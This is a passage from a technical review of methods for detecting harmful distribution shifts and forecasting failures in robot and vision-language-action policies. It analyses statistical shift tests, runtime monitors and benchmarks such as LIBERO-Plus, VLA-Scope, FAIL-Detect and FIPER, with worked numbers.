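Guérin and colleagues also consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen level. They set this aside as a different problem because it applies to sets instead of single images. Farid, Veer and colleagues had already developed a test of this kind for robots in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021). They treat new environments as shifted only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in the training environments. "Environment"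 covers everything outside the robot, including objects, obstacles and wind. The cost of a rollout lies between 0 and 1. For grasping, it is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure.

Nobody knows the expected cost exactly, so the method starts by bounding it. The engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies before looking at the m training environments. Training turns it into a new distribution P, from which the engineer draws one policy π and freezes it. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds performance on unseen cases, then guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

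$$C(\pi) \;\le\; \bar C = \hat C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

Here C is the expected cost in environments like the training ones, and Ĉ is the average cost in the training environments. D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies from its starting point. The bound tightens with more training environments and loosens as D₂ grows. Training minimises the whole right-hand side instead of the cost alone, so one cannot simply apply the bound to a finished policy.

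The robot then attempts the task in n new environments. If the average cost there, C′, is above the bound, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of seeing so high a cost in environments no harder than the training ones:

$$p \le e^{-2n(C'-\bar C)^2}$$

The test flags a harmful shift when the right-hand side falls below a chosen level such as 5%.

If the bound on the failure rate is 0.10, four failures in ten attempts give a p-value of 0.17 and no alarm, while five give 0.04 and an alarm. Smaller increases in the failure rate take many more attempts to detect. The test raises an alarm after about 6 attempts if the robot fails in 60% of them, but it needs about 150 if the robot fails in 20%.

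Farid and colleagues report the value of 0.10 for a policy trained to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with δ = 1%. It doesn't follow from the formula as printed, because the square root alone is at least 0.14 for these numbers. With a bound of 0.14, the test would need six failures in ten attempts instead of five.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the camera images that reach OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. The policy failed in 43 of 100 simulated attempts with unaltered images and in 83 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the view. If the ordinary failure rate were known exactly, about ten attempts would be enough to detect an increase of that size. With changed colours, the policy failed in none of 100 attempts, which is odd given the 43 failures with unaltered images. A test that looks for worse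 performance would therefore not have flagged the colour change.

Farid and colleagues also offer a version based on confidence intervals, which labels an environment harmful, not harmful or unknown. The engineer can limit how often it labels a harmless environment harmful and how often it labels a harmful one harmless. An "unknown" label counts as neither error, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both limits. Like the conformal guarantee, these limits don't ensure that the detector will catch many harmful environments. In simulation, it usually returned "unknown" when the cost in the new environment was close to the training cost.

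### What the robot experiments found

The grasping policy used a depth image taken from above to select one grasp. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the tests flagged the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. When they scattered real mugs over progressively larger areas, the tests did not flag a change until the range reached half a metre, although failures had already been increasing.

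Their other robot was a small drone that used a depth image to choose a manoeuvre around obstacles, and its cost rose as it got closer to one. For comparison, they also ran maximum softmax probability (which did well for Jaeger and colleagues) and MaxLogit, two scores that measure confidence from the policy's output. In one simulated test, the courses had four randomly placed obstacles and an expected cost 0.02 lower than in training. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the test sets as OOD and MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%. Neither of the two confidence scores is a density score on an embedding, so the experiment doesn't measure how such a score would have done. But it does show that a monitor that doesn't take cost into account can flag an easier new environment almost every time, as if it were dangerous.

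The cost-based tests raised no alarm under benign shift, but they were also less sensitive to harmful shift. When the new courses were only slightly harder than the training ones, the confidence scores flagged more of them than the cost-based tests did. On the real drone, ten flights through narrower gaps were not enough for the cost-based tests to raise an alarm at the 95% level.

Wind from a fan, at up to about 5 m/s, was the opposite case, a harmful shift that doesn't show in the depth image. The cost-based tests flagged the strongest wind based on how the drone flew. They did not flag the move from simulation to the real drone in still air, a large change that did little harm to the policy's performance.

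### Monitoring a robot that keeps working

Farid and colleagues judge a fixed batch of rollouts. An operator would rather check after every rollout, but repeating an ordinary statistical test gives it a new chance of a false alarm each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence bound that holds at all times at once. They compute an upper bound U on the model's error rate from labelled test data before deployment. After each new labelled case, they update a lower bound L on the error rate in use, and they raise the alarm when

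$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

The tolerance ε is the largest increase in errors that the operator will accept, such as five percentage points. If the true increase stays within ε, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs. The method works for any model with a bounded loss, so an engineer could apply it to a finished robot policy by counting failures.

Podkopaev and Ramdas gave corrupted handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, and allowed a performance drop of up to ten points before raising an alarm. They tried motion blur, an added zigzag line and a sideways shift of the digit. Only the sideways shift consistently reduced performance enough to raise the alarm, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the three.

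When conditions drift, the guarantee applies to the average error rate since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent rise in failures. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 rollouts and then begins to fail in 30%. If the test tolerates an increase of five percentage points over the initial 5%, the average crosses the 10% threshold only after 250 more rollouts, even with no statistical uncertainty. Starting a new test at every step avoids this dilution but causes occasional false alarms over a long run. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, whose expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

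The same shortage of data limits simpler rules. *ROBOGATE* (2026) recommends tracking a factory robot's success rate over its last 100 cycles, with a warning after a 5% decline and a critical alarm after 10%. If the true success rate is a steady 90%, about 7% of these windows will contain 85 or fewer successes by chance, which is enough to trigger the warning. The rate is rechecked as the window moves, so the chance of at least one false warning grows as the robot keeps running.

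All these methods need the outcome of each rollout, or at least of a sample of them, so a person or an automated system has to check, for example, whether the cup is on the shelf. A density score needs no outcomes after deployment. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the checking by using a second model to label most of the cases and a few true labels to correct its bias. For instance, an automatic judge might report failures in 6% of 1,500 unchecked rollouts. If people check another 100 and find nine failures where the judge found five, the estimate rises by four points to 10%. The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

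With one true label and 15 automatic ones at each step, the monitor detected a harmful increase in image noise about 160 steps after the error rate crossed the limit. A monitor that used only the true labels took about 200 steps, and a monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. The paper tests the method on images, language models and telecommunications, and leaves robots to future work.

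The correction may matter a good deal for robots. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, used a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had placed an object on a tray. In "hover" failures, the object ended up above the tray instead of on it. As training raised the policy's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, the share of hover failures that the judge wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%, although the judge did not change. The total number of wrongly accepted failures still fell, because the policy failed far less often. But measuring the judge's accuracy only on the early policy would have overestimated its ability to catch the later policy's failures.

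### From an environment to a single rollout

A test for harmful shift can eventually show that a new table hurts performance, but only after the robot has failed several times, and the result doesn't distinguish attempts that will succeed there from those that will fail. A runtime monitor has to score each rollout before it ends, so an observed drop in performance can't directly replace that score. It can help train the monitor to score later rollouts.

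Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this with a small network that predicts failure from a VLA's internal features. They train it on early rollouts with known outcomes, then refit only its last layer after each new outcome. The alarm threshold changes only after successful rollouts. It rises by 0.045 if the rollout set off an alarm and falls by 0.005 if it did not, so it settles where one in ten successful rollouts sets off a false alarm.

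They tested the monitor in LIBERO with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and chose most scene changes by their effect on performance. For each harmful type, such as dim light or a moved camera, they picked a strength that brought the failure rate close to 40%. For the benign change, they recoloured the walls, which moved the failure rate on the long tasks from 26% to 27%. For comparison, they scored the Mahalanobis distance from early successes. The table gives the AUROC for failure after a change of conditions, computed by comparing only rollouts of the same task under the same conditions.

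| Test suite | Trained monitor, frozen | Trained monitor, updated | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another SmolVLA | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

Updating from outcomes helped on four of the five suites, but it did not reliably beat the novelty distance. The distance was clearly better on LIBERO-Goal and clearly worse on the long tasks, and the other three differences are within the margin of error. Density scores therefore help predict failure in these tests, even among rollouts that share the same change of scene. The figures leave out the recoloured walls, though, so they can't be used to estimate how often harmless novelty would have set off the distance-based alarm.

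The updated monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successes overall, close to the 10% target. When the light and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, switching to a different task or policy version without signaling the switch to the monitor. In the first ten runs after a switch, a monitor updated from outcomes and a frozen one both had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. By runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor had reached 0.71 and the frozen one was at 0.51. Updating took a couple of dozen runs to help, and before any switch it made the monitor slightly worse.

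The method also depends on accurate and complete outcome labels. Reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the AUROC on every simulated suite, by up to 0.038, and removing half of the labels from the real runs lowered it by 0.060. Labels also go missing when an operator stops a rollout after an alarm, because no one sees whether it would have failed. In simulated replays, stopping half of the rollouts that raised an alarm and letting the rest continue changed the AUROC by at most 0.019. If the robot were stopped at every alarm, it would be impossible to tell which alarms were false.

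## Simulation experiments that change the scene on purpose

In a simulator, researchers can let every rollout run to its end, even if an alarm sounds, so they observe every outcome. They can also choose exactly what is new in the scene. Usually they keep the task and the policy the same, change one thing, such as the lighting or the camera position, and record whether the robot still succeeds.

### Seven kinds of change

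Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran this experiment with the 40 LIBERO tasks and ten policies. They changed the scenes in seven ways:

- **Camera:** the camera that views the whole scene moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene or turns by a few degrees.
- **Robot start:** the arm begins with its joints in different positions.
- **Instruction:** a language model rewrites the command in longer or more roundabout words.
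- **Light:** the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- **Background:** the walls, floor or work surface get new textures.
- **Noise:** blur, fog or distortion degrades the images.
- **Layout:** unfamiliar objects appear, or the target object moves.

They generated 2,000 altered tasks of each kind. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that usually also takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

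| Policy | Original | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Instruction | Camera | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
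| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Changed lighting cut OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%, but π0's only from 94.2% to 79.6%. If a monitor recognised every relit scene as novel and raised an alarm each time, 96% of its alarms would come in rollouts that fail with OpenVLA, but only 20% with π0. The lighting change still harms π0, but four out of five alarms would be false.

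No single ranking of the changes from mild to severe holds for every policy. π0 scored 79.4% with noise and 6.6% with a changed starting position, while UniVLA scored 25.3% with noise and 50.3% with a changed starting position.

### Why a policy tolerates a change

The policy's inputs are part of the explanation. The camera changes in LIBERO-Plus affect only the camera that views the whole scene, so a wrist camera still provides a familiar close-up of the gripper. When the scene camera was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it.

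Fei and colleagues tested this further by replacing camera images with black frames. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. With only the main camera black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. A black frame looks almost nothing like the training images, but a failure alarm triggered by it would have been false in roughly half of these rollouts.

Some changes that leave the image alone hurt performance much more. When Fei and colleagues kept the scene but told the robot to fetch a different object in it, success dropped almost to zero, because the policies tended to keep fetching the original one. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. Its tolerance of reworded instructions therefore seems to come from ignoring them, which is harmless only when the scene makes the task obvious.

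The strength of the change matters too. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a VLA on simulated household tasks with three levels of blur. Success fell from 73.8% without blur to 55.0%, 22.5% and 0% as the blur increased. Moving the robot's base, also at three levels, lowered success by 7.5, 15.0 and 26.3 percentage points, though the smallest drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero. "Blur" is therefore too broad a category to call benign or harmful, even for one policy.

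Two changes can also do more damage together than one would expect from each alone. Write s₀₀ for the success rate in the original scene, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. If each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present, then

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT with both light and noise changed, the rates in the table would give a success rate of 85.8 × 76.7 / 97.1 = 67.8%. Fei and colleagues measured the covariance of the two changes among successful rollouts, which is negative exactly when the true rate, s₁₁, is lower than this formula predicts. It was consistently negative for pairs drawn from six kinds of change. An engineer who has shown that a new lamp and a new tablecloth are each harmless therefore still has to test them together.

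Training can turn a harmful shift into a mostly benign one. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes. Its success rate with a changed camera position rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with a changed starting position, the one kind of change missing from the new training data, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The changed camera positions are still just as far from the original LIBERO demonstrations. If the engineer keeps the original scenes as the monitor's reference set, alarms triggered by these camera positions could be false more than 90% of the time, whereas before fine-tuning they were right almost half the time.

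### Which rates can be compared

The numbers in the table come from the full set of 14,000 altered tasks. To build the final benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of the policies solved and balanced the rest across subtypes, which left 10,030. This filtering mainly removes benign shifts, so the benchmark probably makes novelty look more dangerous than the full set does. Even so, some success rates are higher on the final benchmark than on the full set, perhaps because of the balancing. With changed light, π0 scores 85.0% and OpenVLA 8.1%, both higher than on the full set.

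The two sets are easy to mix up. In *EQC*, Zhang and colleagues list 8.1% for OpenVLA beside 79.6% for π0, although one rate is from the final benchmark and the other is from the larger set.

The same policy can score differently on the same benchmark in different papers. *Reflex* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds on 80.6% of all LIBERO-Plus tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for the policy it presents, 2.1 points above π0.5, which implies 85.7% for π0.5. *Reflex* uses cleaned-up instructions, but using the official ones changes its result by only 0.3 points, so the difference must come from something else, such as how the particular π0.5 model was trained. Comparisons within one paper are safer. The policy in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 98.2% of original scenes and 96.2% of those with a changed starting position, so the change is nearly harmless for that policy.

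Two policies with similar average success rates can also succeed on different scenes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared policies on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. In one pair, the first policy solved 31 tasks with a changed camera that the second failed, and the second solved 28 that the first failed. Their averages almost match, but their outcomes differed on 59 tasks. Each policy had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences are luck, and it would take several attempts per task to tell which ones are real.

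### A novelty classifier as a failure alarm

None of these experiments recorded a novelty score, so they only show what a perfect novelty detector would have got right. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured novelty and outcome on the same rollouts. They ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks in which the robot picks up a bowl from different places. For each task they used 50 unaltered starting scenes and 20 scenes with each of the seven kinds of change, which gave 500 familiar inputs and 1,400 altered ones.

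OpenVLA failed in 649 of the 1,400 altered rollouts. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with a changed layout to 77.5% with a changed camera, and every combination of task and change produced both successes and failures. The kind of change therefore helps predict the outcome but doesn't determine it. A predictor that used only the kind of change, estimated from the first image and the instruction, had an AUROC of 0.674 for failure.

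Their system has two stages. The first decides, before the robot moves, whether the starting scene is novel. It averages OpenVLA's internal vectors for the image and for the instruction, joins the two averages and passes the result to a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Zhu and colleagues trained this classifier on familiar and altered scenes and tested it on tasks absent from its training data. It detected novelty with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.818 for a score based only on similarity to the nearest familiar example, computed on the same inputs.

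At the chosen threshold, the classifier flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 altered scenes (84.6%) and 31 of the 500 familiar ones (6.2%). The 216 altered scenes it missed included 45 that ended in failure. These figures are enough to work out how the classifier would have done as a failure alarm on the altered rollouts:

| | Flagged as novel | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 604 | 45 | 649 |
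| Successes | 580 | 171 | 751 |
| Total | 1,184 | 216 | 1,400 |

It would have flagged 604 of 649 failures (a TPR of 93.1%) but also 580 of 751 successes (a false alarm rate of 77.2%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. An alarm would have raised the estimated chance of failure only from 46% to 51%. The absence of an alarm would have been more informative, since just 21% of unflagged rollouts failed.

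The classifier achieved even this modest result only because it failed to flag some of the altered scenes. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 1,400, so its output couldn't have separated the successes from the failures. The classifier missed more of the changes that did less harm. It flagged every changed camera, the most damaging kind of change, but only 61% of the changed layouts, the least damaging. This is some evidence that a policy's embedding reacts more strongly to changes that matter, but the lighting results in LIBERO-Plus suggest that the pattern could disappear with a different policy.

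The second stage uses another logistic regression to predict the outcome while the robot works. It combines the estimated kind of change with 14 statistics of the robot's actions and a compressed average of OpenVLA's internal features. The action statistics cover the size of the movements, how abruptly they change and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. Zhu and colleagues trained this predictor on rollouts labelled by outcome. Rollouts lasted at most 220 actions, and the predictor's AUROC for failure was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. All 1,400 rollouts were still running at each of these points, so the improvement can't come from easy successes dropping out.

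The next table compares the two stages as alarms on the same 1,400 rollouts. In the last row, a rollout counts as flagged if the risk passed 50% at any point from action 10 to action 60.

| Alarm | TPR | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, before the first action | 93.1% | 77.2% | 16 points |
| Predicted risk at action 10 | 59.9% | 36.1% | 24 points |
| Predicted risk at action 60 | 70.7% | 12.5% | 58 points |
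| Predicted risk at any point up to action 60 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 33 points |

The outcome predictor is much better by action 60, but it needs that time and labelled failures. The last row is closer to the way many monitors work, because an operator who stops the robot at the first alarm can't wait to see whether the risk falls again. Used that way, the predictor would interrupt half of the successful rollouts.

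Removing the internal features from the predictor lowered its AUROC at action 60 from 0.850 to 0.791, while removing the action statistics lowered it to 0.834. The embedding therefore contains a lot of information about failure that the novelty classifier doesn't use. A version of the *SAFE* detector retrained on the same rollouts reached 0.806.

Two of the predictor's errors show what is still hard. In a relit scene, the robot paused while grasping, and the estimated risk of failure at action 60 was 52%, but the robot had a secure grip and finished the task at action 103. In a scene with a new background, nothing looked wrong at action 60 and the estimated risk was 42%, but the robot hardly moved between about action 68 and action 180 and ran out of time.

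When the first stage classifies a scene as familiar, the second stage gives no risk score. Zhu and colleagues are clear that this is not a prediction of success, but it means the operator gets no warning of an in-distribution failure. The 45 failures in unflagged altered scenes would also have gone without a score. Since the first stage runs only once, before the robot moves, it would not detect someone bumping the camera halfway through.

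### Warnings in ordinary scenes

That gap can matter a lot. In Mahato and Ren's experiments on five of LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA failed 43 times in unaltered scenes. A first stage like the one in *VLA-Scope* would have left those failures without a risk score if it had correctly recognised the scenes as familiar.

Mahato and Ren trained a logistic regression on OpenVLA's internal features to recognise the steps just before a failure, using rollouts in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. On steps from failed rollouts of this kind, its AUROC was 0.972. This figure probably overstates how well it would do in new situations, because the training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting states and random seed. With a jittering camera instead of the rectangle, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

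In unaltered scenes, the same monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout. The threshold partly explains this, because it was set at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, which about 5% of steps exceed by construction. Each warning lasts three steps and warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies rollouts of about 380 steps. About 19 steps per rollout would then exceed the threshold, and any two in a row start a warning unless one is already active or has just ended.

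However, the 3.32 warnings are not a false alarm rate, because unaltered rollouts include failures and some of the warnings may have been right. The robot also executed a dummy action whenever a warning was active, which could have changed what happened next. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same rollouts in which they counted the warnings. The result does show that a monitor can rank steps very well and still interrupt ordinary work several times per attempt.

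Mahato and Ren do not explain why no failures occurred with changed colours, so that result is weak evidence of a benign shift until someone repeats it.

### Failing in a changed scene and failing because of it

Mahato and Ren started each rollout with part of the image covered from the same simulated state as an uncovered one. The robot succeeded from 57 of the 100 states with a clear view and from 17 with the view partly covered, a failure rate of 83%. Between 40 and 57 states must therefore have gone from success to failure. The other 26 to 43 failures with the view covered were at states where the robot had also failed with a clear view, so the covering may not have caused them.

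In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pair the rollouts more tightly and count the outcomes of each pair. They first run the policy without interference. Then they restore the same starting state, replay the same actions until the gripper gets close to a chosen object, and change something, for example by moving the camera, the target or the light. The policy then continues in the altered scene. The two rollouts are identical up to the change, so the change causes any later difference.

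They tested each of fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs. Every policy did worse after the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points on average. The drop depended heavily on the kind of change. Switching the light lowered performance by less than four points for thirteen policies and by 7.6 points for the other. Moving the target object lowered it by 23.9 to 52.5 points.

π0.5 failed in 2,741 rollouts with a change, and in 1,365 of those cases it also failed in the paired rollout without the change. So about half of the failures in changed scenes would have happened anyway. These aren't necessarily in-distribution failures, because the benchmark takes its scenes from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, and most of them already differ from the original LIBERO scenes. In a small share of rollouts, the gripper never got close enough to trigger the change.

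Changing the camera view gives the clearest contrast. In a separate experiment on 1,000 cases, Zhang and colleagues tested three policies under three conditions: the original view, the new view from the start, and a switch to the new view partway through.

| Policy | Original view | New view from the start | New view partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
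| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

HiMem-WAM, a policy that keeps a memory of the task, failed in 274 cases after the switch. It had also failed in 208 of these with the original view, so the switch turned 66 successes into failures. It also turned 67 failures into successes. X-VLA failed in 876 cases with the new view, and the switch must have turned at least 558 of these (64%) from successes into failures.

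If a novelty monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 HiMem-WAM rollouts with the switched camera, it would catch all 274 failures by the usual scoring, and 27.4% of its alarms would be correct. But the robot failed in 27.5% of rollouts without the switch, so the alarms would give no information about the risk of failure. With X-VLA, the same alarms would be correct 87.6% of the time, and the camera switch would be a real cause of failure.

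In each of the 66 lost successes, the switch did change the outcome, because everything before it was the same. But a slightly different image can lead to a slightly different movement, and in a borderline attempt that may be enough to decide whether the grasp holds. Such disturbances would help about as often as they hurt, which fits the 66 losses and 67 gains. Showing that a change made failure more likely requires more losses than gains over many pairs, because a single pair shows only that the change altered one outcome.

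All three policies did better when the camera view changed partway through than when they started with the new view, probably because they had already made progress. In 84 cases across the three policies, however, the robot succeeded with the original view and with the new view from the start, but failed when the view switched midway. Stale actions, which the policy chose before the switch and the robot carried out afterwards, can't explain all of these failures, since 13 of the 84 had none. A score based only on the current image would be the same whether the policy had used that camera angle from the beginning or had just been switched to it.

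Zhang and colleagues also tried a response to novelty that doesn't require predicting failure. On 300 cases with sudden image noise, they checked the quality of each image given to X-VLA and repaired it when needed. Success after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, with 33 failures turned into successes and 12 successes into failures. When there was no noise, success was 66.7% without the repair step and 67.0% with it. Repairing every image, including the clean ones, worked about as well. A false alarm that only triggers an image repair therefore does very little harm, unlike one that stops the robot.

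## Rollouts sorted by novelty and outcome

Researchers can test a novelty score on recorded rollouts by computing it at every step and comparing threshold crossings with the outcome. Xu et al. and Römer et al. both did this with monitors built only from successful rollouts, and the novelty scores did better than chance on most tasks. The margin depends heavily on the task, the threshold and how the researchers produced the failures.

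### FAIL-Detect: failure as novelty

FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats failure detection as sequential OOD detection, checking for novelty at every step. It uses only the two latest observations, which combine image features with the robot's state.

Their preferred score, logpZO, comes from a flow-matching network. In training, the engineer takes an observation O from a demonstration, draws Gaussian noise Z and mixes the two into O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1. The network f learns to predict the direction Z − O from the mixture. For a new observation, the monitor takes a single full step from s = 0 and measures where it lands:

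$$\hat Z = O + f(O,0), \qquad \text{score} = \|\hat Z\|^2$$

At s = 0, the mixture is just O, with none of the noise Z. If Z is independent of O, the best prediction of Z − O is therefore −O, and a perfectly trained network would give every familiar observation a score of zero. In practice, the score measures how badly the network reproduces −O, an error that tends to grow away from the training data. This makes logpZO more like random network distillation than a true likelihood. Xu and colleagues instead reason that a familiar observation maps to something that looks like Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one maps to a point far from the origin, where noise is improbable.

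The threshold changes over the course of the task. One group of successful rollouts supplies the average score at each step. A second group shows how far successes can rise above that average, and the threshold is set so that about 95% of them stay below it throughout. A high score therefore raises no alarm at a step where successes usually score high. But Römer and colleagues point out that if a robot grasps the object on its second try, its timing may no longer match the threshold's, even though it is doing the task well.

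The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a frame. Xu and colleagues ran each task normally and with the camera jumping upward partway through. With a flow-matching policy, the jump lowered the success rate from 85% to 63% for the hammer, from 98% to 84% for the can and from 77% to 53% for the frame. With a diffusion policy, the success rate for the can fell only from 98% to 95%.

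The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.75 in simulation and 0.74 on real robots. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, since an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the results. logpZO came first in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons and random network distillation in 4. PCA-kmeans, which compresses the embedding and measures its distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, never came first.

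Half of those comparisons use a "weighted accuracy" equal to the success rate times the TPR plus the failure rate times the TNR, which gives most of the weight to the rarer outcome. On the nut task, where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, a monitor that flagged every rollout would score 0.90. The formula doesn't seem to be a misprint, because the action-consistency score of Agia and colleagues, which flagged a minority of rollouts, got only 0.38 on that task. logpZO did especially well on this metric, so its ranking partly reflects the metric's bias toward monitors that flag rollouts often.

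Many of the alarms make physical sense. The score jumps when the hammer slips during the handover and, on a real robot, when the second fold of a towel fails. These alarms detect something that has already gone wrong. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images.

### Successes with the green towel

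The changes on the real robots were larger. For towel folding, Xu and colleagues started with a crumpled towel and put a blue spatula beside it, and the robot succeeded in 58% of 50 attempts. They write that the robot typically fails to clean up a spill with a green towel. But in their table, a diffusion policy succeeded with the green towel in 52% of 50 attempts, compared with 82% with the usual towels, and a flow-matching policy succeeded with the green towel in 76% of 50 attempts.

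Most scores did worse on these changed scenes when thresholds were set only from ordinary scenes than when they were set in the changed scenes. In some cases every rollout set off the alarm, giving a TNR of zero. If that happened for the flow-matching policy with the green towel, 12 of 50 alarms would be correct and 38 false. Setting the threshold from successes in the changed scene helps, but for the green towel this took 20 successful rollouts, and by then the engineer already knows that the robot can often handle it.

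Xu and colleagues suggest that the successes in changed scenes should perhaps count as failures, because many were slow or jerky and had higher novelty scores than ordinary successes. A stricter definition of success could be reasonable, but it would have to apply to familiar scenes too. Researchers also should not use the novelty score to decide which successes to reclassify, because they test the score against those same labels. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) instead keeps anomalies and failures separate, using a vision-language model to discard harmless anomalies.

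### FIPER: two alarms that must agree

Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, for this problem. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, using rollouts from Agia and colleagues for PushT and PushChair.

| Task | Goal | What changed | Familiar rollouts (success rate) | Altered rollouts (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Push two blocks into matching boxes | Block sizes, box positions | 100 (89%) | 300 (57%) |
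| Stacking | Put a block in a target area | Block sizes, target position | 200 (60%) | 600 (36%) |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into place | Size and proportions of the T | 150 (40%) | 150 (29%) |
| Pretzel (real) | Fold a rope into a pretzel | Rope's position and twist | 0 | 20 (50%) |
| PushChair (real) | Push a chair under a table | Chair's starting pose | 0 | 20 (67%) |

(No whole number of successes out of 20 gives 67%, so one of the PushChair figures must be off.)

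FIPER's observation score is random network distillation on the policy's own embedding. Römer and colleagues also tried it on raw images, which worked significantly worse. The second score, action-chunk entropy, ignores how familiar the scene is and measures how undecided the policy is. At each step, the monitor samples a batch of B action chunks from the policy and divides the space around the robot into cells. For each future step i in the chunk, it counts the share p of samples that place the gripper in each cell c, then adds up the entropies:

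$$s = -\sum_i \sum_c p_{i,c}\,\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

Suppose the policy generates 32 chunks, and at some future step half of them put the gripper in one cell to the left of an obstacle and half put it in one cell to the right. The entropy is 1 bit, even though the two positions are far apart. If the 32 samples all fall in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. Variance can't distinguish these cases well, because samples split between two distant cells may be as spread out as samples scattered across 32.

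FIPER adds up each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. The table gives balanced accuracies.

| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | Observation score | Action entropy | FIPER (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
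| PushChair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

For each method, Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. PCA-kmeans caught 99% of failures on average but also flagged about three quarters of successes (TNR 0.24). Action entropy, which isn't a novelty score, was the best single signal.

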